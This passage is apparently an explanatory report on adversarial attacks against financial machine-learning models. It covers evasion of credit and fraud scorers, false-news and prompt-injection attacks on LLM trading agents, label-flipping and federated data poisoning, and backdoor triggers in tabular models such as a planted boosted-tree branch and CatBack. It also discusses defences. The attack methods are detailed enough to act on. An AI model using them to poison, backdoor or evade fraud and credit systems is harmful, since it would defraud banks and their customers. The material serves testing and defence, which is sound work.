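| Logistic regression | 14% | 26% |
| Neural network | 10% | 3% |
| Transformer | 14% | 33% |

DeepFool's success rate against the neural network was almost certainly only 3% because the attack missed evasions that exist. PGD found evasions for 10% of the defaulters while staying within its limit, and DeepFool could have made the same changes. A lender that had run only DeepFool would have chosen the neural network because of this misleadingly low rate.

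The mask made the attack much less effective. The study measures performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random repaid loan above a random defaulted one. A PGD attack on all fields lowered the AUC from about 0.90 to 0.74 in a preliminary test. With the mask, the AUC fell only to between 0.86 and 0.87.

Even the masked records may not all be valid. Debt-to-income ratio depends on income, but the mask lets the attack change each separately. A borrower could therefore claim a higher income and a ratio that doesn't match it, which a lender could catch with simple arithmetic. Requiring the ratio to match the income might weaken the attack, or it might steer the attack towards applications that pass the check, as happened with the instalments in *FraudBench*.

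Zeng and colleagues found a much larger effect on loans from the same platform, but the two studies can't be compared directly because they used different samples, fields, limits and measures. Zeng and colleagues also let the borrower change the loan amount and term, which the credit-scoring study kept fixed.

### Attacks on trading agents

Recent experiments on trading have focused on agents built from large language models, which read news and decide whether to buy, sell or hold. An outsider can change what such an agent reads by publishing false information. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested this on 15 US stocks with a small agent built around OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They call their most direct method "fact poisoning", but it is an evasion attack in the usual sense because it does not change the training data.

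The agent first made a decision for each stock from price data and ordinary news. The researchers then added a fabricated item and counted any change in the decision or the number of shares as a success. False news succeeded in 61.7% of runs, while prompt injections and similar attempts to override the agent's instructions succeeded in 13.8%. As a control, the researchers repeated the decisions 150 times without an attack, and none changed.

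Two short items, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief who resigned after admitting inflated revenue, changed the decision on every stock in every repetition. Because repetitions on the same stock are not independent, Wang and Saxena count this as 15 successes and give a 95% interval of 78% to 100%. Removing a named source or an urgent tag such as "BREAKING", without changing the claim, could reduce the success rate from 100% to zero.

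A larger model did not solve the problem. GPT-4o completely resisted some of the attacks but changed its decision in 93% of runs that used direct false claims, and GPT-5, a reasoning model, did no better. The attack success rate fell to 9% when several agents were arranged under a central one, but was 74% when the agents debated as equals.

A human trader might also sell on hearing that a chief executive had been arrested, so a changed decision doesn't always mean the model is faulty. The weakness is that the agent can't check whether the report is true. The experiment also places the false item directly in the agent's news, while a real attacker would first have to get a post into the feed. The 62% result can't be applied to other agents. Wang and Saxena cite an attack on a Bitcoin trading agent, AutoRedTrader, that succeeded in 26.67% of cases.

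*TradeTrap* (2025) fed trading agents coordinated false news while leaving prices unchanged. One agent overreacted and lost much of its advantage over the market benchmark. Another kept stable returns, which the paper attributes to structural limits on the agent. Its decisions still followed the false stories, so a firm that tested only for losses would have passed the agent.

Because agents like these have no row of fields to mask, the nearest equivalent is to restrict which sources can trigger a trade and to hold large orders until a second, independent source confirms the news. This slows trading, which matters to anyone who trades on news.

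### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training adds altered records to the training data with their correct labels. In its ideal form, the developer chooses the model's parameters w to minimise the loss under the worst change that the attacker could make to each record:

minimise over w: Σ max L(f_w(x′), y), where x′ ranges over the permitted changes to x

Developers can't compute that maximum exactly for a neural network, so they use an attack such as PGD to approximate it. The training then protects best against attacks that resemble the one they used.

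Zeng and colleagues found that adversarial training was the strongest defence for their neural network wherever they could apply a mask. PR-AUC under attack rose from 0.105 to 0.316 on the Lending Club loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online payments, and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated payments, but it fell slightly on the European payments. They don't report how the defended models scored on unaltered records, so their results don't show whether the training lowered those scores.

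The credit-scoring study measured both. It mixed altered records into a fifth of the training data, using one attack or a mixture. These are its results for the neural network:

| Attack used in training | Good borrowers approved | Defaulters caught, no attack | Defaulters caught, PGD | Defaulters caught, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 77.3% | 69.7% | 75.1% |
| PGD | 86.5% | 71.3% | 88.8% | 68.8% |
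| DeepFool | 81.0% | 78.7% | 76.4% | 78.4% |
| Mixture | 86.2% | 71.9% | 76.5% | 70.5% |

The PGD-trained model caught more defaulters when the attack altered their applications than when the applications were truthful. The study's explanation is that the attack shifts the fields by a fixed amount, and the trained model learns to recognise the shift. A borrower who knew this could change the figures by a different amount. The same effect may explain why Zeng and colleagues' defended model scored higher on attacked loans than the undefended one did on unaltered loans.

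Training on DeepFool attacks gives better evidence of a real improvement. The resulting network had not been trained on PGD attacks, yet PGD lowered the share of defaulters it caught by only 2.3 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the undefended network. For the transformer, DeepFool training reduced the drop under DeepFool from 25.4 points to 1.5.

Adversarial training only slightly reduced performance on unaltered records. ROC AUC fell from 0.901 to 0.895 with PGD training and to 0.900 with DeepFool training. The table shows that the PGD-trained model caught 6 percentage points fewer defaulters, but this alone overstates the loss because the model also approved 4 points more good borrowers. Much of the change came from the model being less strict, which the lender could reverse by moving the threshold. To compare two models fairly, a lender should first set their thresholds so that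 both approve the same share of good borrowers.

Training on several attacks is a sensible default when a bank doesn't know which one to expect, but the protection did not carry over well to random corruption of the fields. Both studies applied adversarial training to models with gradients, so they offer no comparable evidence for boosted trees. A bank that uses boosted trees could add successful black-box evasions to the training data, then run the attack again from the start against the retrained model.

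One form of input validation pulls unusual values back into a normal range. Zeng and colleagues capped values at three standard deviations from the mean, and the PR-AUC under attack stayed the same on the loan dataset and fell on the other three. This is probably because their attack moves each field by at most 0.1 standard deviations, so it rarely pushes a value past the cap, while the cap hides the extreme values that make some genuine frauds stand out.

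The other idea is to reject records that break a rule, such as a loan with the wrong instalment. This hardly affects honest customers if the rule is correct, and it would have stopped nearly all the attacks that ignored validity. It does little against an attacker who builds the rule into the attack, which raised the number of valid flips from 3.7 to 2,832.3. A lender should have such checks anyway, but should not count them as a defence against anyone who knows the formula.

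The ensemble did badly under attack. With the mask in place, its PR-AUC was 0.030 on the online payments, compared with 0.412 for the undefended neural network, and 0.093 on the simulated payments, compared with 0.501. It was clearly ahead only on the European payments, where the test set contained only a handful of frauds. Because the ensemble averages three scores, one badly fooled model may drag the result down. Zeng and colleagues include the ensemble to compare models, not to defend the neural network, so the figures don't rule out ensembles in general, but they give a bank little reason to buy one for protection.

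A lender can also prevent an attacker from editing some fields by verifying them. If it confirms income with an employer or through a bank account, an applicant can no longer change that field by typing a different number, and the loan model becomes more like the one for online payments. The field keeps its predictive value, so the model loses no accuracy. Verification takes time and leads some applicants to give up, but the lender can limit both problems by checking only the applications that would be refused if the income were somewhat lower.

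## How is data poisoning simulated, and what does it do to a fraud or credit model?

To simulate data poisoning without a trigger, testers corrupt a copy of the training data, retrain the model on it and compare the result with a model trained on clean data. The number of bad records can be very small. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated thieves who got about 55 to 200 fraudulent transfers into an Italian bank's dataset of 476,000. The simulated thieves stole between €42,000 and €1 million from 30 customers, although an unknown part of that loss came from ordinary evasion rather than poisoning.

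### How bad records reach the training data

The most direct way to poison the data is to label it falsely, like the disputes clerk at the example bank. An investigator on the anti-money-laundering team could also close alerts on a friend's accounts as harmless. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of research on trustworthy AI in finance, rates such attacks as highly damaging for some quantitative and compliance tasks, but says they require more upstream access to the data.

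Attackers can poison the training data without an insider by inventing customers. Suppose a lender has made 40 loans to newly self-employed people and 12 of them defaulted, a rate of 30%. A gang takes out 60 small loans under false names with the same profile and repays them all. The default rate falls to 12%, the next model rates the group as fairly safe, and the gang applies for large loans that it never repays. Every label was correct when the model was trained on it. The attack is slow and expensive because the gang has to pay interest and wait for the small loans to run their course. Its applications also have to be believable. As Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, an income that doesn't fit the applicant's employment status can raise suspicion.

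A thief can also poison the data by getting away with fraud, because the next model learns to treat unreported fraud as genuine. *Curie* (2016), an early paper on protecting classifiers from poisoning, warned that retraining opens a system to attack because the new data comes from an environment that includes attackers. However, a payment must get past the current model before it can enter the data as genuine. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) applied the same restriction to detectors in industrial plants. Only data that raised no alert went into retraining, so the attacker had to shift the model gradually.

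Banks also train models on data they buy, such as credit-bureau files or lists of suspicious devices, so one corrupted feed could affect every bank that subscribes to it. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an experiment on a fraud model for online shops and warns that any model trained on third-party data is vulnerable to similar attacks.

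### The attacker's problem has two layers

Let D′ be the training data after the attacker has altered at most m of its records. The attacker wants to

maximise over D′: G(w′), where w′ minimises over w: Σ L(f_w(x), y), summed over the records in D′

L is the training loss, and G is the attacker's gain, such as the number of frauds that the trained model misses. This is a bilevel optimisation, meaning one problem is nested inside another. In the inner problem, the bank trains its model on the data it has. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses that data, knowing how the bank will train on it.

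Evasion is easier than poisoning because the model stays fixed while the attacker searches. In poisoning, each candidate D′ produces a different model, which the attacker has to train to find out exactly how much damage that candidate does. There are about 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 of the example bank's 200 frauds for relabelling. A simpler method chooses the frauds one at a time, each time relabelling the one that does the most harm. It needs 3,810 training runs: 200 to choose the first fraud, 199 for the second, and so on down to 181 for the twentieth.

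Researchers have found methods that need less computation for some models. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes a gradient method for choosing which labels to flip. It works on several linear models, including logistic regression, even when the attacker cannot see inside them. For trees, *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024) studies another way to pick the most harmful labels, and assumes that the attacker knows the training data, the algorithm and its settings. A disputes clerk would rarely know that much, so a test that assumes this knowledge probably overstates what the clerk could do.

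### Running the test on the card-fraud model

The tester needs a copy of the whole training process, including the steps that compute card histories and assign labels. The test then goes like this:

1. Train several models on clean data for comparison.
2. Corrupt a set share of the records in the way the imagined attacker would.
3. Retrain with the same settings, keeping any checks that normally reject bad data.
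4. Score the clean and poisoned models on later payments whose labels the attacker could not touch.
5. Repeat with more and less bad data, and with different choices of records.

Testing several shares of poisoned data matters because damage does not always grow with the amount of bad data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) flipped between 5% and 20% of the labels in two image datasets. On one dataset, a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with a flat boundary, lost the most accuracy, 6.6 percentage points, when 10% of labels were flipped, so a tester who tried only 20% would have underestimated the risk.

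Suppose the clerk at the example bank relabels 20 of the 200 frauds as genuine. This changes only 0.02% of the 100,000 payments but 10% of the frauds, and the effect depends on which 20 the clerk picks. Say the data contain 25 gift-card purchases made just after midnight, 20 of them fraudulent. A model that has learned this pattern gives such a purchase a score of about 0.8, and the bank blocks it because the threshold is 0.5. If the clerk spreads the false labels evenly over all kinds of fraud, 18 of the 25 purchases are still labeled fraud, so the score falls to 0.72 and the bank still blocks them. If the clerk instead relabels the 20 gift-card frauds, the score falls to about zero and the bank lets the purchases through.

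If a gang then makes 20 more such purchases in a month, the model misses all of them, and recall falls from 75% to 65%. At €500 per fraud, the bank loses an extra €10,000, above the €3,000 limit in its test plan. Yet accuracy falls only from 99.85% to 99.83%. A test should therefore include carefully chosen labels as well as random ones. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), another survey, notes that an attacker can do more harm by choosing strategically.

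### Why the overall poisoning rate misleads

Experiments often state the poisoning rate as a share of all records, which is misleading when one class is rare. If a tester flipped 5% of the example bank's labels at random, about 10 frauds would become "genuine" and 4,990 genuine payments would become "fraud". Fewer than 4% of the 5,180 payments labelled as fraud would then be actual frauds. The resulting model would be so obviously bad that the bank would never release it, so the test would not show what a careful clerk could do by changing 20 labels.

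*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) demonstrates the problem using recordings of vehicles, about 3% of which were trucks. The researchers relabelled 48 trucks as cars, which was 0.5% of the training data but roughly a sixth of the trucks. The attack succeeded on 95.7% of trucks, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

The paper also shows that getting every record in a class wrong lowers overall accuracy by at most β, the class's share of the data. That limit is 3 percentage points for the trucks and 0.2 points for the example bank's frauds. A bank could easily mistake a 0.2-point drop for random variation between training runs, so a test report should measure the damage in recall and money.

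### An attack on fraud detectors that retrain

In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues observed that researchers had developed most attacks against static systems, while fraud detectors process a constant stream of payments. Paladini and colleagues simulated such a stream in what they believed was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection.

They used real genuine transfers from an Italian bank's online customers. The bank's data contained too few frauds, so they generated most of the frauds artificially, bringing the total to about 1% of transfers. The simulated thieves have infected customers' devices, which lets them see past transfers and send new ones. They proceed in four steps:

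1. Study a customer's usual amounts and times, and draft a transfer that fits them.
2. Check the draft on a substitute model, and lower the amount until the model accepts it or the theft is no longer worthwhile.
3. Send the transfer. If the bank's detector blocks it, the thieves lose access to that customer. If it passes, the bank stores it as genuine.
4. Wait for the bank to retrain, which it does every one or two weeks, and then try to steal more.

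Each simulation covered 30 customers over two months, and the researchers ran each setting three times. Black-box thieves trained a substitute detector on the same bank's transfers from about two years earlier, while white-box thieves had an exact copy of the detector. The thefts in the table are averages over three strategies, from cautious to greedy, with retraining every two weeks. The last detector combines a random forest with an autoencoder, a neural network that flags unusual records.

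| Detector | Genuine transfers wrongly flagged | Stolen, black-box | Stolen, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 4.4% | €291,000 | €920,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 | €502,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 | €673,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 | €424,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 | €294,000 |
| Random forest with autoencoder | 9.4% | €53,000 | €274,000 |

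Paladini and colleagues conclude that simpler models such as the SVM let thieves steal the most. But the more genuine transfers a detector flagged, the less the black-box thieves stole from its customers, so some of the random forest's advantage may come from raising more false alarms. Even the SVM flagged 44 of every 1,000 genuine transfers, compared with about one in 1,000 at the example bank, so a bank with fewer false alarms might lose more.

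Thieves with partial knowledge, who knew which fields the detector used and when it retrained but had no copy of it, generally did about as well as black-box thieves, though somewhat better against the random forest.

It is unclear how much of the loss came from poisoning, because the study doesn't compare the results with a detector that never retrained or one that retrained on correct labels. The thieves planned to raise their amounts whether or not the detector retrained. An accepted transfer also raises the customer's recent average, which makes the next, larger transfer look less unusual even without retraining. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks made little difference overall, which would be surprising if retraining caused most of the damage. The clearest exception was the neural network, against which white-box thieves stole almost twice as much when it retrained weekly.

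A bank that repeats the experiment should run the same attack on three models: one that is frozen, one that retrains with the accepted frauds labelled genuine, and one that retrains with them labelled fraud. The effect of poisoning is the extra loss caused by the false labels.

The simulation also assumes that customers never report thefts, so the thefts continue until the detector catches one. Many real customers would report a missing €3,000 within days. Each report would stop a theft and correct a label, so the losses in the table are probably too high.

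Lunghi and colleagues doubted that outsiders could add enough payments to poison a live system. The experiment on Italian data gives some reason to question that view, because the injected transfers made up only 0.01% to 0.04% of the data. But it can't refute the view, because it doesn't show how much the false labels contributed. Ventura's 2022 thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, describes the same weakness, but it isn't independent confirmation because two of the same researchers supervised it.

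### What changes for credit and money laundering

The evidence for credit models is more indirect. *When AI Meets Wall Street* argues that a method of slowly injecting poisoned data would carry over to credit-default and fraud models that retrain continuously, and could shift their thresholds while accuracy looked stable. This inference is plausible, but a lender can't use it to estimate a loss.

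Lenders also get their labels late, because it can take years to learn whether a borrower will repay. Poisoned records therefore take a long time to enter the data and even longer to cause visible losses. Worse, a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If false "default" labels lead the model to refuse a group of good borrowers, there will be few new loans to that group to correct the mistake. The lender eventually discovers false "repaid" labels because it makes more of those loans and loses money on them.

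Money laundering usually has no victim to report it and correct a wrong label, as a cardholder does when a thief uses their card. The bank therefore depends on its investigators' decisions to label transactions. If they review only alerts, any laundering pattern the model misses goes back into the training data as normal behaviour. A tester can simulate this by removing the alerts for one known laundering pattern, retraining the model several times and checking whether it still recognises the pattern.

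### Poisoning a model that banks train together

In federated training, several banks build one model without exchanging customer records. A coordinator sends them the current parameters w, each bank trains on its own data and returns a change Δᵢ, and the coordinator averages the changes from all K banks:

w_new = w + (1/K) Σ Δᵢ

A dishonest bank, or an intruder in an honest bank's systems, can send any change to the shared model without altering payment records. In a group of ten banks, it can send a change of 10d to move the model by d. One defence, norm bounding, limits the size of each change to τ, so one bank in ten can move the model by at most τ/10 per round.

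*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) tested attacks on general federated training with this defence in place and 3,400 honest participants. Adding 179 fake participants, 5% of the new total, lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and adding 1,458, or 30%, lowered it by 17 points. By the paper's estimates, 179 fake participants would cost an attacker $179. Taking over 170 of the honest participants would cost $17,000 and lower accuracy by 3 points.

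These numbers are more realistic for an app on thousands of phones than for a group of banks, which would notice 179 new members. But in a group of ten banks, a single compromised member makes up 10%. A tester can simulate this by dividing one bank's data into ten parts and corrupting one. Dividing it by region or customer type is more realistic than dividing it at random, because honest banks also differ from each other, which makes a compromised one harder to spot.

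The coordinator can't inspect the members' customer records, so it is hard to find out which member poisoned the model. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) presents a method for identifying malicious members after an attack. The method was accurate on several benchmark datasets, even against attackers who adapted to it.

### Defences when the bad records look ordinary

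The cheapest defence against insiders is provenance, a record of where each label came from and who changed it. If one clerk changes 20 labels from "fraud" to "genuine", the record shows the changes even when the payments look normal. The bank can also require a second person to approve such changes. Provenance doesn't help with fraud that nobody reports, because nobody has tampered with those labels.

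Outlier removal deletes unusual records before training. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018) does this with a detector built from a small set of trusted data. Paladini and colleagues compared two versions of outlier removal with their own defence, which adds artificial frauds to the training data. The table shows how much each defence changed the amount black-box thieves stole.

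| Detector | Outlier removal, nearest neighbours | Outlier removal, autoencoder | Artificial frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | +11% | −19% | −91% |
| Neural network | +11% | −15% | −57% |
| Logistic regression | −3% | +13% | −75% |
| XGBoost | +30% | −5% | −99% |
| Random forest | +25% | +46% | −93% |
| Random forest with autoencoder | +7% | +17% | −6% |

Outlier removal failed because the thieves designed their transfers to resemble the customer's own. It can also harm fraud detection, because many real frauds are outliers that the model needs to learn from. The researchers attribute the increases and decreases to the random choice of victims. If so, a difference of 30% or more between two settings in this experiment may only reflect which victims were chosen.

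The researchers made artificial frauds by taking genuine transfers, keeping the amount and time, changing details such as the recipient and internet connection, and labelling the results as fraud. At each retraining, they added the ones that the current detector missed to the training data. The defence worked mostly by stopping the thieves' first attempt. Once thieves got past it, their later, larger transfers were harder to stop. Against white-box thieves, it reduced average losses by 24% to 76%, depending on the detector, but it also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%. The defence assumes that the training data was clean before the attack. The researchers left attacks designed to counter this defence for future work.

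A bank can also look for wrong labels directly. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed a way to find suspicious records and relabel them. A simple version compares each record's label with those of the most similar records. This might catch a few scattered changes, but it would miss the changes made by the clerk who relabelled all 20 gift-card frauds, because their nearest neighbours now carry the same false label. Where correctly labelled frauds are scattered among genuine payments, an automatic rule might relabel them as genuine, which would help the attacker. It is safer to send suspicious records to an investigator.

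Robust training is meant to limit the influence of bad records, for example by giving less weight to those that fit the model poorly. A rare but real fraud also fits poorly, so the model may learn less from the cases it needs. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes experiments in which carefully chosen false labels succeeded even against robustly trained models. Another method trains separate models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote, so that each bad record can corrupt only one model. To outvote 20 corrupted models, the bank would need at least 21 clean ones, or 41 in total. Each would train on only about five of the 200 frauds, which is too few to learn from.

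A trusted holdout set can reveal poisoning even when the poisoned records look ordinary, because it measures what the finished model does. The example bank could have a separate team confirm 200 recent frauds, deny the clerk access to them and test every new model on them. A fall in recall from 75% to 65% would be a clear warning, but missing one or two more frauds could be chance. The team should also look at which frauds the old model caught and the new one misses. If most are midnight gift-card purchases, somebody should check the labels on purchases of that kind. The holdout set can't show whether the model has become worse at detecting a kind of fraud the set doesn't contain, and it will also lack frauds that nobody reported.

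Once the holdout set shows damage, the bank has to find the cause. Retraining without each record in turn would take 100,000 training runs, and *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* describes this approach as impractical for many applications. If the bank has good provenance records, it can instead retrain without whole groups of records, such as those one clerk relabeled, and check whether recall recovers.

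Waiting before training on new payments gives customers time to report fraud. Suppose customers report 60% of missed frauds within two weeks and 95% within eight. Of the 50 frauds that the example bank's model misses in a month, 20 would still be labelled legitimate after two weeks, but only two or three after eight. However, an eight-week wait means the model isn't trained on the latest eight weeks of payments, so it may miss new kinds of fraud. The bank can reduce this delay by using confirmed frauds immediately and holding back only unreported payments. It then has to correct for the unusually high share of fraud in the most recent data.

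BaFin gives monitoring for model drift, a gradual change in a model's behaviour, as an example of a measure that firms have to document and review regularly. Slow poisoning can escape such monitoring if the bank compares each model only with the previous one. If a model catches one fraud fewer after each weekly retraining, the weekly change is small, but after 20 weeks the model catches 130 frauds instead of 150. The bank should also compare new models with a fixed version from several months earlier, using the same trusted fraud cases.

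A bank that discovers poisoning can roll back to an earlier model if it kept that model and its training data. The older model may miss newer kinds of fraud, so it is mainly a stopgap while the bank corrects the data and retrains. The bank also has to know how far back to go. If a dishonest clerk changed the labels, the bank can find the date in the log of label changes. If thieves' accepted payments entered the data over many months, there may be no recent clean version, and the bank would have to trace and relabel those payments before training a new model.

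## How does a backdoor get into a model during training?

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a small number of training records that share a trigger and carry the label the attacker wants. In most experiments on tabular data, poisoning 1% to 3% of the records made the trigger work at least nine times out of ten. The clearest exception is a pair of models for detecting car-insurance fraud, where the trigger mostly failed even with 1,000 added records.

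A working backdoor must produce the attacker's decision when the trigger is present and leave ordinary decisions unchanged. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate on records with the trigger and the accuracy on clean records.

### Three routes into the model

Most experiments use poisoned data. The attacker slips m records into the training set, and the bank then trains on them with its own code:

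minimise over w: Σ L(f_w(x), y) over the honest records + Σ L(f_w(T(x)), y*) over the m poisoned records

Reducing one sum hardly increases the other, because clean records almost never contain the trigger. A flexible enough model can make both small at once, so the backdoor may not reduce accuracy at all.

The second route is through the training code. A program that loads records in batches could add the trigger to a few of them and change their labels in memory. The stored data would not change, so an auditor who checked every record in the database would find nothing.

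An attacker can also edit the parameters of the finished model. This takes skill in a neural network, where each parameter affects many decisions, but it is easy in boosted trees, which add up their trees' outputs before converting the sum to a probability. At the example bank, an attacker could append one tree that checks for a florist purchase between four and five in the morning for an amount ending in 37 cents. The tree outputs −8 if all three conditions are true and 0 otherwise. A payment with the trigger that used to score 0.95 now scores 0.006, and every payment without it keeps its old score.

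The routes also differ in how long the backdoor lasts. Poisoned records stop working once they are too old for the bank to train on, and edited parameters disappear when the bank next trains a model from scratch. Altered code plants the backdoor again at every retraining.

### How the card-fraud model learns a trigger

In this example, the bank's contractor added the florist trigger to copies of 100 known frauds and labelled the copies genuine. The bank's model has a separate field for cents, because a decision tree given only the full amount would struggle to pick out every amount ending in 37 cents.

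The first trees learn the usual signs of fraud and give the copies high fraud scores, because the copies match real frauds in most fields. But the copies are labelled genuine, so these high scores count as errors. A record labelled genuine with a fraud score of p adds −ln(1 − p) to the training loss. A copy that scores 0.9 therefore adds 2.3, and 100 such copies add 230. A genuine payment that scores 0.001 adds only 0.001, so all 99,800 of them add about 100. Later trees are trained to reduce the remaining errors, and the errors on the copies are now among the largest.

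The later trees can't fix those errors by ignoring the usual signs of fraud, because the 100 original frauds are still in the data with their correct labels. Each copy differs from its original only in the merchant, the hour and the cents, so the trees split on these fields and give the copies' combination of values a strongly negative output.

The backdoor may not need the merchant, the hour and the amount all to match. If hardly anyone buys flowers at that hour, the merchant and the hour are enough to distinguish the copies from other transactions, and the finished backdoor may work for any amount. A tester who plants a trigger should also try parts of it, since a trigger with fewer conditions is easier for a thief to use and more likely to occur by accident.

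Accuracy on clean data doesn't reveal the backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a florist purchase between four and five in the morning for an amount ending in 37 cents. If 4 in every 100,000 honest payments are florist purchases in that hour, and 1 in 100 of those ends in 37 cents, the trigger would occur by chance about once in two years at 100,000 payments a month. Even then, the payment would probably be genuine, and the model would be right to approve it.

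A backdoored model may score better in validation than a clean one. If the bank holds back a random fifth of the contractor's file, about 20 of the copies end up in the validation set with their false labels, and the backdoored model's predictions match those labels.

To measure the backdoor's effect, the tester adds the trigger to fraudulent transactions that a clean model blocks, then runs them through both models. The clean model is needed for comparison because a small florist purchase may pass even without a backdoor. Suppose 147 of 150 altered transactions pass the backdoored model and 45 pass the clean one. The attack success rate is 98%, but the backdoor accounts for only 102 of the 147.

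### Why triggers in tables differ from triggers in images

In an image, a trigger can be a small coloured square in one corner, because any pixel can take any colour and a model can recognise the shape that neighbouring pixels form. A row of financial data has no such shapes, since the order of its columns is arbitrary. A trigger in financial data must also use valid values, because an impossible age would stand out.

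A single field in a table carries far more information than a single pixel in an image. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* that altering one field was usually enough to trigger a backdoor. Triggers with two or three fields needed only slightly less poisoned data.

The study compared two kinds of trigger. An out-of-bounds trigger sets a field to its largest value in the data plus 10% of the field's range. No clean record has such a value, so the model learns the trigger easily, but a simple range check would catch it. An in-bounds trigger sets three important fields to their most common values. Each value looks normal on its own, and the attacker checks that clean records rarely or never combine them.

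In finance, someone also has to submit data containing the trigger after the model is trained. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, a 2024 case study by Kühlem, Otten and colleagues from the insurer Debeka and the University of Koblenz, points out that an insurance applicant can slightly misstate their weight but can't safely lie about their age. An attacker who uses age or home city in the trigger therefore has to decide in advance which customers will benefit.

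### Early experiments on loans and insurance

Pleiter and colleagues tested three transformers designed for tabular data on several public datasets, including one of 589,000 loans. When the trigger was an out-of-bounds value in a single field, poisoning 3% of the training data made the attack succeed almost 100% of the time in all but one case, even with the least effective field. At lower poisoning rates, the choice of field could change the amount of poison needed by a factor of 20 or more. A field's importance to the model's ordinary decisions did not reliably predict how well it worked as a trigger.

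In-bounds triggers required more poisoned records, up to 3% of the data, and usually had success rates close to 100% as well. Accuracy on clean records barely changed. On the loan data, the attacks reached 100% against XGBoost, the boosted-tree model, at very low poisoning rates. Five runs of the same in-bounds attack on the loan data had success rates ranging from 81% to 99% against DeepFM, another kind of neural network, so a tester should train more than one backdoored model before reporting a rate.

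On a physics dataset, the in-bounds trigger values already led a clean model to the attacker's chosen class in most cases. A high success rate on that dataset is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, which is why a clean model is needed for comparison.

An attacker can also leave every label correct and add the trigger only to records that already belong to the target class. This method suits attacks on financial models because outsiders can often supply records but not labels. It requires more poisoned data, however. In a test on forest-type data, the attack on a transformer called TabNet needed 121 altered records, compared with 37 when labels were also changed. On the loan data, it needed twice the poisoning rate for about the same success. These tests used out-of-bounds values, which a lender's application form might reject.

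Kühlem and colleagues attacked four insurance models. Boosted trees and a neural network predicted health-insurance claims, and another model of each kind detected car-insurance fraud. The health models were trained on data from 11,123 customers. The attackers' records described people with expensive risks, such as smokers with diabetes, but gave them low claims. An insurer relying on the resulting predictions would charge such customers too little.

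Adding a single record halved the health models' prediction for that record. The models might only have memorised one customer, so the researchers also created 20 variations that kept the trigger, such as a certain disease, city and job, but changed most of the other fields. The median prediction for these also fell after only a few added records. All three triggers worked on both models, and the models' overall error did not noticeably change.

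The fraud models were much harder to attack. The researchers added up to 1,000 records labelled genuine to the 12,335 training claims. When the added records were identical, it usually took at least 200 before the model accepted even the copied claim. The most successful attack needed 40 copies. It was against the neural network and used a trigger that included a car make found only three times in the training data. When the records varied outside the trigger, as a careful attacker would prefer, none of the triggers worked on the boosted trees. Only one had much effect on the neural network, and it was unreliable even with 1,000 records.

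The researchers suggest several reasons for the difference. The fraud data had more fields and fewer rare values that strongly affected the prediction. The fraud models were also simpler, and a much more complex version of the boosted trees was much easier to attack. The developers had also built the fraud models to catch as many frauds as possible, accepting many false alarms. The boosted trees wrongly flagged 639 of the 1,450 genuine claims in the test data.

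The training settings fit this last explanation. Each fraudulent claim counted 16 times as much as a genuine one in the neural network and about 60 times as much in the boosted trees, so a record falsely labelled genuine had little influence. A bank's model that raises few false alarms might not resist a backdoor as well.

Ordinary preprocessing could defeat an attack too, although the study did not measure how often. If an insurer deletes duplicates, 200 identical records become one. The health network also dropped columns that had little correlation with claims, including those for some individual categories. An attacker who built a trigger around a city whose column the insurer dropped would have planted no backdoor. At the example bank, rounding amounts to whole euros would remove the 37 cents from the contractor's trigger. An insider who knows these steps can build a trigger from fields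 that preprocessing leaves unchanged.

### CatBack and the problem of measuring success on rare fraud

CatBack, the attack that Tajalli and colleagues published in November 2025, calculates its trigger instead of choosing it by hand. It first turns each category into a number between 0 and 1 according to how often it occurs. If the most common category appears c_max times, a category that appears c times becomes

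r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1).

Small offsets give equally common categories different numbers. The attacker can then use gradients on all the fields, including card type or occupation, to find one change δ that pushes many different records towards the chosen decision. The calculation also penalises altered records that stray far from the most common values. The attacker adds δ to a share of the training records, changes their labels, converts the numbers back to valid categories and hands over the data. The poisoned records do not all end up with the same values because each record starts from different values.

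With 1% of records poisoned, the CatBack attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests, and accuracy on clean data stayed about the same. CatBack also worked on XGBoost, which has no useful gradient, because the researchers calculated the trigger on a neural network and then trained XGBoost on the poisoned data.

The researchers compared CatBack with two simpler triggers, one made of random valid values and the other of the most common values, following the earlier in-bounds method. The table gives success rates at a 2% poisoning rate, with the rarer class as the target. FT-Transformer is one of the neural networks.

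| Data | Model | Random values | Common values | CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | FT-Transformer | 86.8% | 15.2% | 99.6% |
| Census incomes | XGBoost | 100.0% | 18.6% | 99.5% |
| Bank marketing | FT-Transformer | 96.0% | 28.8% | 99.9% |
| Bank marketing | XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Card payments | FT-Transformer | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Card payments | XGBoost | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

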